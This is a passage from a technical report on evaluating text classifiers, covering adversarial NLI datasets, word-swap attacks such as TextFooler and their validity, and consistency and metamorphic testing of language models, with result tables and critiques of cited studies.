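| Classifier | Training data | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |

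This BERT model scores zero on the first test set because the set contains only pairs that the model got wrong. Gupta and colleagues' best scores in 2023 were 66.0, 53.5 and 49.6 percent.

Training RoBERTa on ANLI did little to reduce its reliance on known spurious cues. Its accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning rose from 62.1 to 80.6 percent, but its accuracy on the hard part of SNLI, where cues in the hypothesis mislead, rose only from 84.5 to 84.7 percent. *Adversarial NLI* lists word overlap among the skills that benefited, yet RoBERTa's score on that test fell from 67.9 to 67.4 percent. The people who wrote ANLI's examples had found weaknesses in the models, but not necessarily a reliance on these cues. In the first round, 38 percent of their examples involved numbers and quantities.

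### Whether data collected against one model are fair

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using a test set made up of one model's errors as a benchmark. Such a set favours any model that makes different errors, even if it makes just as many, because the examples the new model would get wrong are not in the set. Developers could raise their scores by choosing training data that make their model unlike the old one. The selection also removes examples of skills the old model had mastered, so nobody would notice if a new model lacked them.

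ANLI's results illustrate the first problem. For the second test set, writers had tried to fool certain models. RoBERTa trained on the same data as those models scored 19.3 percent on this set. BERT scored 32.6 percent with less training data, although it was the weaker classifier on both SNLI and MNLI. On the third test set, RoBERTa scored 20.4 percent and BERT 33.4 percent. Ranking the two by these scores would put the weaker classifier first.

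Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found the same pattern in ANLI and in AdversarialQA, a reading comprehension dataset. Data collected against stronger models were harder for models in general, but they disproportionately lowered the performance of the model used to collect them. Such test sets therefore measure some real difficulty. They are least trustworthy for comparing that model, or its close relatives, with others.

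Kiela and colleagues' partial solution is to have writers try to fool two models with different architectures. The second and third rounds of ANLI had already used several models, but all were versions of RoBERTa and probably shared most of their weaknesses. Mixing architectures spreads the disadvantage more evenly across models, but the resulting test still lacks examples of the skills that every model in the mix has mastered.

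A better approach is to compare error rates while writers search for examples that fool each model. If each model has its own writers, no model is tested on examples chosen because another model got them wrong. Kiela and colleagues propose this error rate as a measure of progress, and Bowman and Dahl themselves say that such competitions could supplement an ordinary benchmark. The comparison is fair only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult. These conditions can easily fail, as in ANLI's third round, where the overall error rate rose slightly when the passages changed.

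### Edits that change the correct answer

An attack counts as a success when the classifier's answer no longer matches the original label, but that answer may be right if the edit has changed the correct label. Jin and colleagues give the example of the premise "a kid with red hat is running", which entails "a kid is running" but is neutral toward "a girl is running". When they asked people to label original and edited texts, the labels agreed for 92 percent of the film reviews and 85 percent of the SNLI pairs.

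Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, had raters judge whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier method, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In one case, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake because the edit had changed the meaning.

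A change in meaning doesn't always change the label. "Riveting" and "charming" mean different things, but both are praise. Conversely, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern from early modern English. The low ratings are therefore a reason to distrust reported success rates, but they don't show how many of the successes were false.

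Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgements and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20. Some of the remaining edits are convincing. For example, BERT's prediction flipped when a review advised readers to skip "the films" instead of "the film". But the strict thresholds also exclude some harmless edits, so the lower rate may understate how often such edits can change a prediction.

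The constraints can also determine which attack looks best. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than had been reported for GeneticAttack. But when Morris and colleagues tested both under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often.

### A recount of five attacks

Gupta and colleagues recounted the success of TextFooler and four other attacks against their 19 models. Let C be the set of test examples that a model f classifies correctly, x′ the edited version of x, and y(x) the correct label of x. The usual success rate is

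(1/|C|) · Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ y(x)],

where the sum runs over C. Their stricter rate is

(1/|C|) · Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ y(x), and y(x′) = y(x), and the detector accepts x′].

The second condition excludes edits that change the correct label. The third excludes edits that a separate classifier, the detector, recognises as attacks. TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on MNLI, was 94.9 percent by the first formula and 6 percent by the second.

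Both exclusions need a closer look because GPT-4, which judged whether each edit had changed the correct label, had an estimated error rate of 10 to 20 percent. It judged that three of the five attacks had changed the label in about 40 percent of the MNLI examples on average. If it was equally likely to err whether or not the label had changed, the true figure would be between 33 and 38 percent, so the attacks would still have changed many labels. On AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, GPT-4's rates ranged from 11 to 32 percent, and the lowest could be almost entirely due to its mistakes.

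Label changes can explain only part of the drop. If 40 percent of TextFooler's edits against GPT2-XL changed the label, at least 55 percent of the edits were still valid and fooled the model. The detector must then account for most of the remaining fall to 6 percent. Gupta and colleagues had trained this detector, a BERT model, to distinguish MNLI's original training examples from versions edited by TextFooler, so it was tested against the same attack it had been trained on. It did worse against most of the attacks it had not been trained on, though it still caught between 40 and 84 percent of their valid successes on MNLI, except those from an attack called BAE, which evaded it more often.

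A detector could bring the attack success rate to zero by rejecting every text, so Gupta and colleagues checked how often the detector rejected unedited texts. It rejected 6.6 percent of them for MNLI and 0.8 percent for AGNews. However, the attacks were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could add the detector's acceptance of the text as a constraint and keep searching.

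The sample was also small. Each success rate comes from 100 examples, or fewer after excluding those the model got wrong, and 6 percent of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 13 percent. That uncertainty is small compared with a drop of 89 points.

The appropriate success rate depends on the purpose. A company that runs a detector in front of its classifier should count only the attacks that evade the detector and fool the classifier. Someone who wants to know what the classifier has learned should exclude edits that changed the correct label but keep those the detector caught, because the classifier still got them wrong. For GPT2-XL, the success rate would then probably be more than half.

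### What word swaps leave out

Valid word swaps still cover only a small part of how language can vary. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that researchers took their idea of robustness from image recognition, where it means giving the same answer for every input within a small distance. A classifier that is robust around "the movie was good" will give the same answer for "the film was nice", but it may still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses a similar opinion in different words. A small distance between word vectors also doesn't guarantee a similar meaning, since "good" and "bad" often lie close together.

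They propose to test robustness to a linguistic rule instead. A rule for simple negation might turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "it is false that the movie is good". The correct label may change, and the classifier has to follow it. Let p be the classifier's performance on ordinary examples and p′ its performance on the texts that the rule produces. The classifier is robust to the rule if

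average p′ ≥ p − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance.

This definition catches overstability, which a synonym search cannot. A sentiment classifier that ignored "not" could keep its answer under every synonym swap and still fail the negation rule. However, someone has to write the rule and check that each new text still belongs to the task. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska use templates to write the rule, and suggest that people do the check when a language model generates the texts. Their measure is again an average, taken over one linguistic phenomenon at a time, so a classifier can pass it and still fail on a sentence that a determined attacker would find.

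## Consistency testing

Consistency testing judges a text classifier by whether its answers to related inputs fit together. Forecasts can be checked in the same way. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage, and anyone can check this without knowing how the tournament will end. Supporters of the method argue that a model that has learned a task gives related answers to related inputs. A model that relies on a spurious cue is likely to make a mistake when an edit changes the cue but not the correct answer, or the correct answer but not the cue.

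A tester can change ordinary texts slightly and count how often the classifier's answers are inconsistent, without having to search for failures. Many of these checks need no labels, so they also work on a million unlabelled reviews or on questions that nobody can answer yet.

### Rules that link inputs and answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, from which the World Cup example comes, put all such checks into one general form. Suppose that whenever a relation P holds between some inputs, a relation Q must hold between their correct answers. A model f is consistent with this rule if

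P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

for all inputs. The table gives one example each of four common kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | First input | Second input | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | "Nolan's new film drags" | "Spielberg's new film drags" | Same sentiment label |
| Directional change | "The room was clean" | "The room was clean, but the staff were rude" | The probability of "positive" must not rise |
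| Symmetry | Does sentence A mean the same as B? | Does sentence B mean the same as A? | Same answer |
| Negation | "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" | "Will half or less of the US Senate be women in 2035?" | The probabilities must add up to 1 |

A classifier breaks the directional rule if adding the complaint about the staff raises its probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.85. It breaks the symmetry rule if it accepts "How do I learn chess?" as a paraphrase of "What is the best way to learn chess?" but rejects the same pair in the opposite order. If a model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 for the two Senate questions, the total is 0.2 too low, so at least one must be off by 0.1 or more.

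A single violation proves that the model is wrong on at least one of the inputs, but not which one. This holds only if the relation between the inputs really guarantees the expected relation between their correct labels. Adding or removing "not", for example, can change the correct label, so a test shouldn't require the prediction to stay the same. Symmetry holds for only some NLI labels. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, but "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is making music" and not the reverse. Passing a test proves much less than failing one, since a model can be consistent and wrong.

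### Forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They used rules for negation, for rewording and for quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest. Their fourth rule was Bayes' rule, which says that for any two events A and B

P(A | B) · P(B) = P(B | A) · P(A).

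They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score was above 0.2. The third column of the table shows what a score of 0.2 means in terms of the models' answers.

| Rule | Question sets | Strong violation | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | The sum differs from 1 by more than 0.2 | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Rewording | 104 | Two versions differ by more than 0.2 | 30.8 | 12.5 |
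| One-way change | 50 | Rank correlation with the expected order is below 0.6 | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | The two sides differ by more than 0.04 | 68.6 | 58.8 |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 except on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complicated checks may keep exposing failures as models improve. This is less convincing because their threshold was stricter for Bayes' rule. They took the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of 0.04 counted as a strong violation, while the two answers in a negation pair could be off by as much as 0.2.

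A model that answers at random will also contradict itself, so Fluri and colleagues took the median of several answers to each question. In a separate check, they asked exactly the same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the strong violations.

To make GPT-4 more consistent, they then told it to write down the opposite question first and answer both. This reduced strong violations of the negation rule from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but strong violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. That rise is only five questions, so it may be due to chance. Still, there was no sign that training a model to obey one rule would make it obey the others.

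Their legal experiments are closer to ordinary text classification. In one, GPT-3.5 read short descriptions of 1,560 real suspects and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers made ten variants of each description, changing only the criminal record to make it better or worse. For 78 suspects (5 percent), GPT-3.5 denied bail with one record but granted it with a worse one. This inconsistency reveals an error even when the right decision is unknown.

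In the other experiment, a BERT-type classifier read the facts of a case and predicted whether a court would find a human rights violation. GPT-3.5 reworded one fact per case, and the researchers checked that the meaning had survived. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction flipped only when the classifier had been close to undecided. When they picked the fact the classifier attended to most, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, but only 7 percent of the "violation" predictions did. The second version is an adversarial test as well as a consistency test, because it uses the model's internals to choose the edit. The two results also show how much a failure rate depends on which edits the tester tries.

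### CheckList

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, organises tests by the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, names, synonyms or the order of events. It has three types of test, illustrated here with invented examples for a classifier that decides whether two questions are duplicates.

1. A minimum functionality test checks simple cases with known answers. "Is Anna older than Ben?" and "Is Ben older than Anna?" are not duplicates.
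2. An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the answer, such as misspelling "older" as "oldr".
3. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should affect the answer. If two duplicate questions ask about the population of Chile, changing "Chile" to "Peru" in one of them should turn the answer into "not duplicates".

Only the second and third types are consistency tests as this report uses the term. The first is a small challenge set, although it takes little work to label because one template can produce hundreds of examples with the same correct answer.

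Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their 19 models on QQP, a dataset of question pairs from Quora, and then ran 53 of these CheckList tests on them. All the models had an accuracy above 89 percent on the ordinary test set, but they reached 95 percent on fewer than 45 percent of the CheckList tests. They scored below 60 percent on 15 to 35 percent of the tests, including seven on which every model did. The smallest OPT model had the lowest overall CheckList accuracy, at 51 percent.

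Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off. On several tests, accuracy dropped by 10 percent from a smaller to a larger version of the same model. Fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2 did no better than the older T5-11B.

These results are strong evidence that a model can score high on QQP and still have basic gaps. They are weaker evidence of how often those gaps matter. CheckList tests even rare constructions separately, so a model can fail many tests and still make few mistakes on real Quora questions. A failed test also doesn't show that the classifier relies on a spurious cue. A classifier that calls the two questions about Anna and Ben duplicates may be counting shared words, as QQP's training data encourage it to do, but it could fail the misspelling test because it has never seen "oldr".

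### Contrast sets and counterfactual edits

Templates produce simple, repetitive sentences. In 2020 Gardner and his colleagues proposed starting from real test examples instead. Experts on a dataset make small edits to an example that change its correct label. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. For instance, "The cast is superb, and the two hours fly by" might become "The cast is superb, but the two hours crawl by, and I wanted my money back". A sentiment classifier that relies on "superb" will get only one of the two right.

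The usual score for contrast sets is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model answers every member correctly. Unlike a check for invariance or symmetry, it needs labels. It is also stricter than per-example accuracy. If a model answers each member correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it answers all k members of a set correctly with probability pᵏ. For a set of four and 85 percent accuracy, that is about 52 percent.

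A model that relies on a cue can score far below this figure. If the cue is the same in every member of a set, the model gives every member the same answer, so it cannot get them all right when their labels differ. On pairs with opposite labels, such a model would get 50 percent of individual answers right but score 0 percent on contrast consistency.

Gupta and colleagues used contrast sets to test Flan-T5-11B, a model already trained on the ordinary training data for nearly all the datasets involved. They gave it an instruction and eight worked examples. On every dataset, its contrast consistency was well below its performance on the original examples alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not improve consistency on any dataset, and sampling several chains of reasoning and combining their answers helped on only two.

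Part of this gap arises because getting a whole set right is harder than getting one example right, even for a model that uses no spurious cues. A fairer comparison would be between contrast consistency and pᵏ, or between accuracy on the edited examples and accuracy on the originals. Gupta and colleagues' comparison with the 2020 results avoids this problem because it uses the same measure for both. Consistency had risen a lot on four datasets, including the IMDB film reviews, but on BoolQ and DROP, two reading comprehension datasets, it had not improved as much as scores on the original examples. Consistency was high only on IMDB. Llama-2 and Tülu-2 were less consistent on average than Flan-T5, although they are newer.

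Also in 2020, Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to revise film reviews and SNLI pairs just enough to change the label. The revised texts can be used for testing or added to the training data. If a positive review and its negative revision both mention Spielberg, his name no longer predicts the label within that pair, and neither does any other word the workers left unchanged. Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments work the same way.

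The best of Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored 94.5 percent on the revised film reviews, only 2.1 points below its ordinary accuracy. The best score on the revised SNLI pairs was 82.9 percent, 9.2 points below that model's ordinary accuracy. T5-11B showed no such drop when trained on WANLI.

Contrast sets take fairly little work to make. Gupta and colleagues estimate that an expert can write 1,000 examples in about a week. Like challenge sets, they are limited by what the expert thinks to test, but the problem is milder because the expert doesn't have to suspect a particular cue. An expert who changes "fly by" to "crawl by" can catch a classifier that relies on "superb" without having suspected that word.

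### Paraphrases and opposites

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues treated agreement between a model's answers to reworded questions as a measure in its own right. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) recounts their finding that models of the BERT family often gave contradictory answers to paraphrases of the same factual question.

A year later Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, objected that researchers meant different things by "consistency" and mostly tested one kind on one or two tasks. Their benchmark combines five kinds:

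- Semantic consistency requires the same answer after a paraphrase.
- Negational consistency requires a different answer after an edit that gives a text the opposite meaning.
- Symmetric consistency requires the same answer when the two sentences change places.
- Transitive consistency concerns chains. If A entails B and B entails C, then A must entail C.
- Additive consistency concerns combined texts. If two reviews are both positive, the text made by joining them must be positive too.

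They applied these to seven datasets, leaving out combinations that make no sense, such as negating a sports report to change its topic. Human raters checked that paraphrases were close enough to the original sentences and that opposites were far enough from them. The table shows how often three of the fourteen models broke the first two rules. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, MRPC of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, and RTE and SNLI of NLI pairs.

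| Dataset | BERT-base, paraphrase (%) | RoBERTa-large, paraphrase (%) | BERT-base, opposite (%) | RoBERTa-large, opposite (%) | T5-large, opposite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20.5 | 10.2 | 87.2 | 40.8 | 19.7 |
| MRPC | 16.6 | 8.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 | 25.2 |
| RTE | 15.8 | 9.8 | 76.9 | 24.6 | 15.9 |
| SNLI | 11.0 | 7.9 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 5.8 |

BERT apparently handled opposites well on SNLI and very badly on the other datasets. Jang and colleagues persuasively attribute its low failure rate on SNLI partly to a spurious cue. They made their SNLI test by taking entailed pairs and reversing the meaning of the hypothesis, so the correct answer was always "contradiction". In SNLI's training data, 68 percent of the pairs with a negation in the hypothesis are contradictions, so a classifier could pass the test by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction and ignoring the premise. T5, which was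 trained on several tasks together, may have applied the same cue to the other datasets.

A tester could guard against this by also using pairs in which adding "not" turns a contradiction into an entailment. "A man is playing a guitar on stage" contradicts "The man is asleep" but entails "The man is not asleep". Jang and colleagues left such pairs out because reversing a hypothesis does not reliably have this effect, but human raters could have picked out the pairs where it does.

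The failures on MRPC may also come from a cue. Adding "not" to one of two paraphrases leaves nearly all their shared words in place, so a classifier that relies on word overlap would still label them equivalent, as BERT did with the scrambled sentences in PAWS. Jang and colleagues conclude that the models "entirely fail to understand the opposite meaning", which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

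Models broke the other rules less often, with one exception. Swapping the two sentences in each MRPC pair changed 7.6 percent of BERT-base's answers, although their order is irrelevant to the task. Five people who judged 30 pairs each were inconsistent 0.7 percent of the time, or on about one answer in 150. Joining two reviews with the same label almost never caused an error. The exception was transitivity on WiC, a dataset about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Every model broke this rule about half the time, even when it had answered both earlier links in the chain correctly.

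Larger versions of a model were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Training on TextFooler's adversarial examples made RoBERTa more consistent on MRPC but less consistent on film reviews. Jang and colleagues suspect that many of the adversarial texts were bad paraphrases. They also note that about 45 percent of the inconsistent answers involved a change in sentence structure, such as from active to passive, which TextFooler cannot produce because it only swaps words.

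### Metamorphic testing of language models

Software testers have used the same idea, which they call metamorphic testing, since the 1990s. It addresses the oracle problem, which is that for many programs nobody can say what the correct output is for a given input. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks whether the outputs satisfy a metamorphic relation, a rule of the form "P implies Q". The paper reviews 93 studies that combine the method with language models, and the number of such studies has grown quickly since 2024.

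LLMORPH is a tool that automates this procedure for language models. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) report finding 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks in the literature, 36 of which the tool implements. One relation is that extra spaces should not change the answer. In one test, GPT-4o was asked which geological features glaciers form, given only a passage stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. It answered "unknown" to the original text and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces. Which answer is better is debatable, but at least one must be wrong.

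Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on question answering, NLI, sentiment analysis and relation extraction. Over about 561,000 test runs, the models violated the consistency relations 18 percent of the time on average. These relations range from tolerating extra spaces to ignoring an added random sentence, so a different selection could easily have raised or lowered the average.

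*LGMT* (Logic-Grounded Metamorphic Testing; Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives its relations from formal logic. It starts with reasoning problems that, much as in NLI, give premises and a conclusion and ask whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown. Each problem also exists as a logical formula. A program rewrites the formula into an equivalent one, and a language model translates the result back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The answer should stay the same under all 20 relations.

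The researchers ran six models on 3,091 pairs of problems. The original problems have labels, so the researchers could also calculate how often a model got both versions right.

| Model | Correct on the original (%) | Correct on both (%) | Answers differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.3 | 56.8 | 26.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5 | 61.0 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 52.4 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.9 | 55.7 | 24.7 |
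| o4-mini | 69.4 | 56.2 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4 | 56.7 | 29.4 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were almost equally accurate on the original problems, but Claude was clearly more consistent. Of the problems that GPT-5.2 solved in their original form, it got 22.5 percent wrong after the rewrite. Giving the models examples with step-by-step solutions reduced the share of differing answers for some models, including GPT-5.2 (to 18.6 percent), but not for DeepSeek Chat.

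Reordering, repeating or otherwise rearranging the premises changed 16.3 percent of the answers, while replacing meaningful terms with abstract ones such as "property P" changed 33.1 percent. One model correctly judged a conclusion about text summarisation software to be true, but answered "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the terms. Zhou and colleagues infer that models rely on the words instead of the logical structure. This would make the vocabulary a spurious cue, since the task is supposed to depend on structure alone, though people also find abstract problems harder to follow.

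Changes to the conclusion affected 33.8 percent of the answers, but some of these changes produced very odd sentences. One relation adds a false alternative, for example by appending "or five times five equals one" to "TikTok has chat features or video features". The addition does not change whether the sentence is true, but it makes the input unusual.

The method is also easy to apply badly. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) tested a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on about 200 reviews. The classifier kept its answer for all the reviews after synonym replacement, 98.5 percent after typing errors and 96.5 percent after changes in word order. When they inserted a negation, the answer flipped in only 28.5 percent of cases, and they concluded that the classifier has trouble with negation.

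Flaws in the edits make this conclusion unreliable. One negated review begins "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable", which is ungrammatical and does not express the opposite opinion. In another, "a bad thing" became "a not bad thing", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive. The relation requires this change, yet the paper lists it as a violation. The perfect score for synonyms may not mean much either. The replacements came from a fixed list of words, and if few reviews contained those words, most of the texts would have stayed the same.

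Consistency is harder to measure when a model writes free text instead of choosing a label. De Zarzà and colleagues reworded 19 science problems and automatically scored how similar each solution's text was to a reference solution. They called a response stable if the rewording changed this score by less than 0.05. The smaller of two Qwen3 models was the most stable of the seven tested, with 79.6 percent of its responses stable. But two solutions can have similar wording and end in different numbers, so a stable score is weak evidence that the answers agreed.

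### False alarms

In consistency testing, as in adversarial testing, an edit that changes the correct answer can make a good classifier look wrong. Cho and colleagues checked 937 of LLMORPH's reported violations by hand and found that between 0 and 70 percent were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. An average failure rate of 18 percent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which relations produced it.

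Rewriting formulas instead of sentences should reduce false alarms, since the formulas are guaranteed to be equivalent and only the translation into English can introduce errors. Zhou and colleagues found five false alarms (1.4 percent) among 360 violations that LGMT reported, four from bad translations and one from misreading a model's output. However, GPT-5.4 screened the cases first, and people checked only the 54 it flagged, so any bad translations it missed are among the other 306. If 5 percent of those were also false alarms, the overall rate would be 5.6 percent, which is still low compared with the worst of LLMORPH's relations.

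Most tests on ordinary text cannot rely on a formula, so they need another way to filter the edits. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used two automatic checks. They studied small models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, news articles and reports from software projects. For each text, they found the word whose removal most affected the prediction, then deleted it or had a language model replace it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb". Other edits inserted misleading words.

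Their first check asks an NLI model whether the original x entails the edited text x′ and whether x′ entails x. The score is the smaller of the two probabilities:

min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)).

Both directions are necessary because deleting information usually preserves entailment in one of them. "The film is funny and moving" entails "The film is funny", but the second does not entail the first. An edit passes if the score is above 0.08.

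The second check is for naturalness. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, here GPT-2. An edit fails if

ln(perplexity of x′ / perplexity of x) > 0.3,

that is, if it raises the perplexity by more than about 35 percent. Taking the ratio means that a text that was unusual to begin with does not count against the edit.

The checks changed some results substantially. The table shows the share of edits that changed DistilBERT's prediction, first for all edits and then for only those that passed both checks.

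| Texts | Deletion, before (%) | Deletion, after (%) | Rewriting, before (%) | Rewriting, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 17.57 | 1.71 | 7.10 | 2.54 |
| News articles | 2.37 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| Software reports | 4.03 | 2.42 | 11.08 | 8.48 |

For film reviews, deletion looked more than twice as effective as rewriting before the checks and less effective after them. Chen and Besenk conclude that unfiltered edits greatly exaggerate how fragile the models are. This is probably right, but the filtered figures may understate fragility, because two texts can have the same label without entailing each other. For example, removing "superb" from a review full of other praise removes information, but the review is still positive.

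An audit by crowd workers supports this. They judged that 66 of the 108 edits the entailment check had rejected preserved the label, as did 94.7 percent of the 189 it had accepted. These figures assume that two column headings in the published table are the wrong way round. As printed, the table implies that only 73 percent of the accepted edits kept their label. It also implies an overall rate of 64 percent, which is inconsistent with the paper's own breakdown by type of edit, where the rates range from 74 to 90 percent. Swapping the headings gives an overall rate of 82 percent, which is within that range.

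The 94.7 percent success rate doesn't show that the check is reliable. With a threshold of 0.08, the check accepts edits even when the NLI model gives entailment a low probability. One of the paper's examples of a valid edit changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", with a score of 0.65. A classifier could reasonably change its answer from positive to negative here. The NLI model may also rely on spurious cues. If it relies on word overlap, it will be too lenient with edits that leave most of the words in place.

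More importantly, the 5.3 percent error rate applies to accepted edits in general, whereas a developer needs to know how many of the reported failures are false. Edits that change the label are much more likely to change the prediction, so they will be over-represented among the failures. In the audited sample, about 81 percent of the rewrites passed both checks. If 5.3 percent of these changed the label, roughly 43 of every 1,000 rewrites did. Averaged over all models and datasets, 46 of every 1,000 rewrites counted as verified failures, so in the worst case nearly all of the failures could be false alarms. The true share is probably much lower, but only an audit of the failures themselves, like those of LLMORPH and LGMT, could establish it.

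## What each kind of test finds and misses

Adversarial and consistency tests often use the same edits. If a classifier correctly labels a review negative, but labels it positive after a synonym swap that doesn't change the reviewer's verdict, the swap is a successful adversarial attack. The classifier has also violated invariance, because it gave different labels to two texts with the same correct label. Any successful attack that preserves the correct label exposes such a violation.

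The attack success rate does not count every inconsistent answer, because it covers only texts that the classifier got right at first. It excludes cases where the classifier gets the original review wrong and the edited one right. With three or more labels, it also excludes cases where the classifier switches from one wrong answer to another.

### Average and worst case

Let x be one of n test texts and x′ one of m label-preserving edits of it. The average consistency of a classifier f is

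(1/n) · Σ (1/m) · Σ 1[f(x′) = f(x)],

where the outer sum runs over the texts and the inner sum over the edits of each text. The correct label y does not appear in the formula, so the tester doesn't need to know it. Accuracy under the worst edit, in contrast, counts a text only if the classifier answers y for the original and for every edit. The tester needs the label, and one failure among the m edits is enough to lose the text.

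Average consistency and accuracy under attack can differ widely. If each of 20 edits independently changes the answer 5 percent of the time, average consistency is 95 percent. The chance that the answer stays the same under all 20 edits is 0.95^20, or 36 percent, so an attacker who can try them all succeeds on 64 percent of the texts that the classifier got right. If the classifier was 90 percent accurate before the attack, its accuracy falls to 32 percent.

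The effects of real edits on the same text are rarely independent, since a borderline review may flip under many edits and a clear one under none. In one extreme case, 5 percent of the texts flip under all 20 edits and the rest never flip, so an attacker who can try every edit succeeds on 5 percent of the texts. In the opposite case, each text flips under exactly one of its 20 edits, and the attacker succeeds on all of them. Average consistency is 95 percent in both cases, so on its own it is a poor guide to how well an attacker would do.

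A tester can choose separately whether to use labels and whether to look for the worst case. For example, a tester can search for the worst inconsistency without labels, or report average accuracy over random edits of labelled texts.

### A classifier that looks only for a name

An extreme version of the Spielberg example shows how much test results depend on the edits. A classifier answers "positive" if a review names Spielberg and "negative" otherwise. The tester has 100 reviews that name him, 90 of them positive. The table compares this classifier with one that always answers "positive" and one that labels every review correctly.

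| Test | Name rule (%) | Always "positive" (%) | Perfect reader (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 100 reviews | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Consistency under synonym swaps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attack success with synonym swaps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency when another name replaces "Spielberg" | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Attack success when another name replaces "Spielberg" | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast pairs correct (same name, opposite verdict) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

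Synonym swaps don't change names, so the name rule scores perfectly on both the adversarial and the consistency tests that use them. Replacing the name changes all 100 of the rule's answers to "negative". In 90 cases the original answer was right, so the attack succeeds. In the other 10 the answer changes from wrong to right, which violates invariance but is not a successful attack. In each contrast pair, both reviews name Spielberg, so the rule labels both positive and gets one wrong.

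The permitted edits therefore determine what either test can find. More reviews or a more thorough search through synonyms would not expose the name rule. An invariance test also would not expose the classifier that always answers "positive", because its answer never changes. To tell a classifier that ignores directors' names from one that ignores everything, the tester needs some edits that change the correct label.

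Searching helps when the permitted edits include one that exposes the cue, but the tester doesn't know which one. Suppose each review has 999 permitted synonym swaps and one permitted change of name. The name rule's average consistency is 99.9 percent, but an attack that tries every edit always succeeds. A tester who samples 20 of the 1,000 edits at random for each review will include the change of name for about two of the 100 reviews, and could easily dismiss two odd results as noise. An attack such as TextFooler, which begins by deleting each word in turn, would show almost immediately that the name matters, although its usual synonym swaps might not include a replacement for it.

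### Searching for contradictions in chess

Fluri and colleagues combined the two methods to test Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same.

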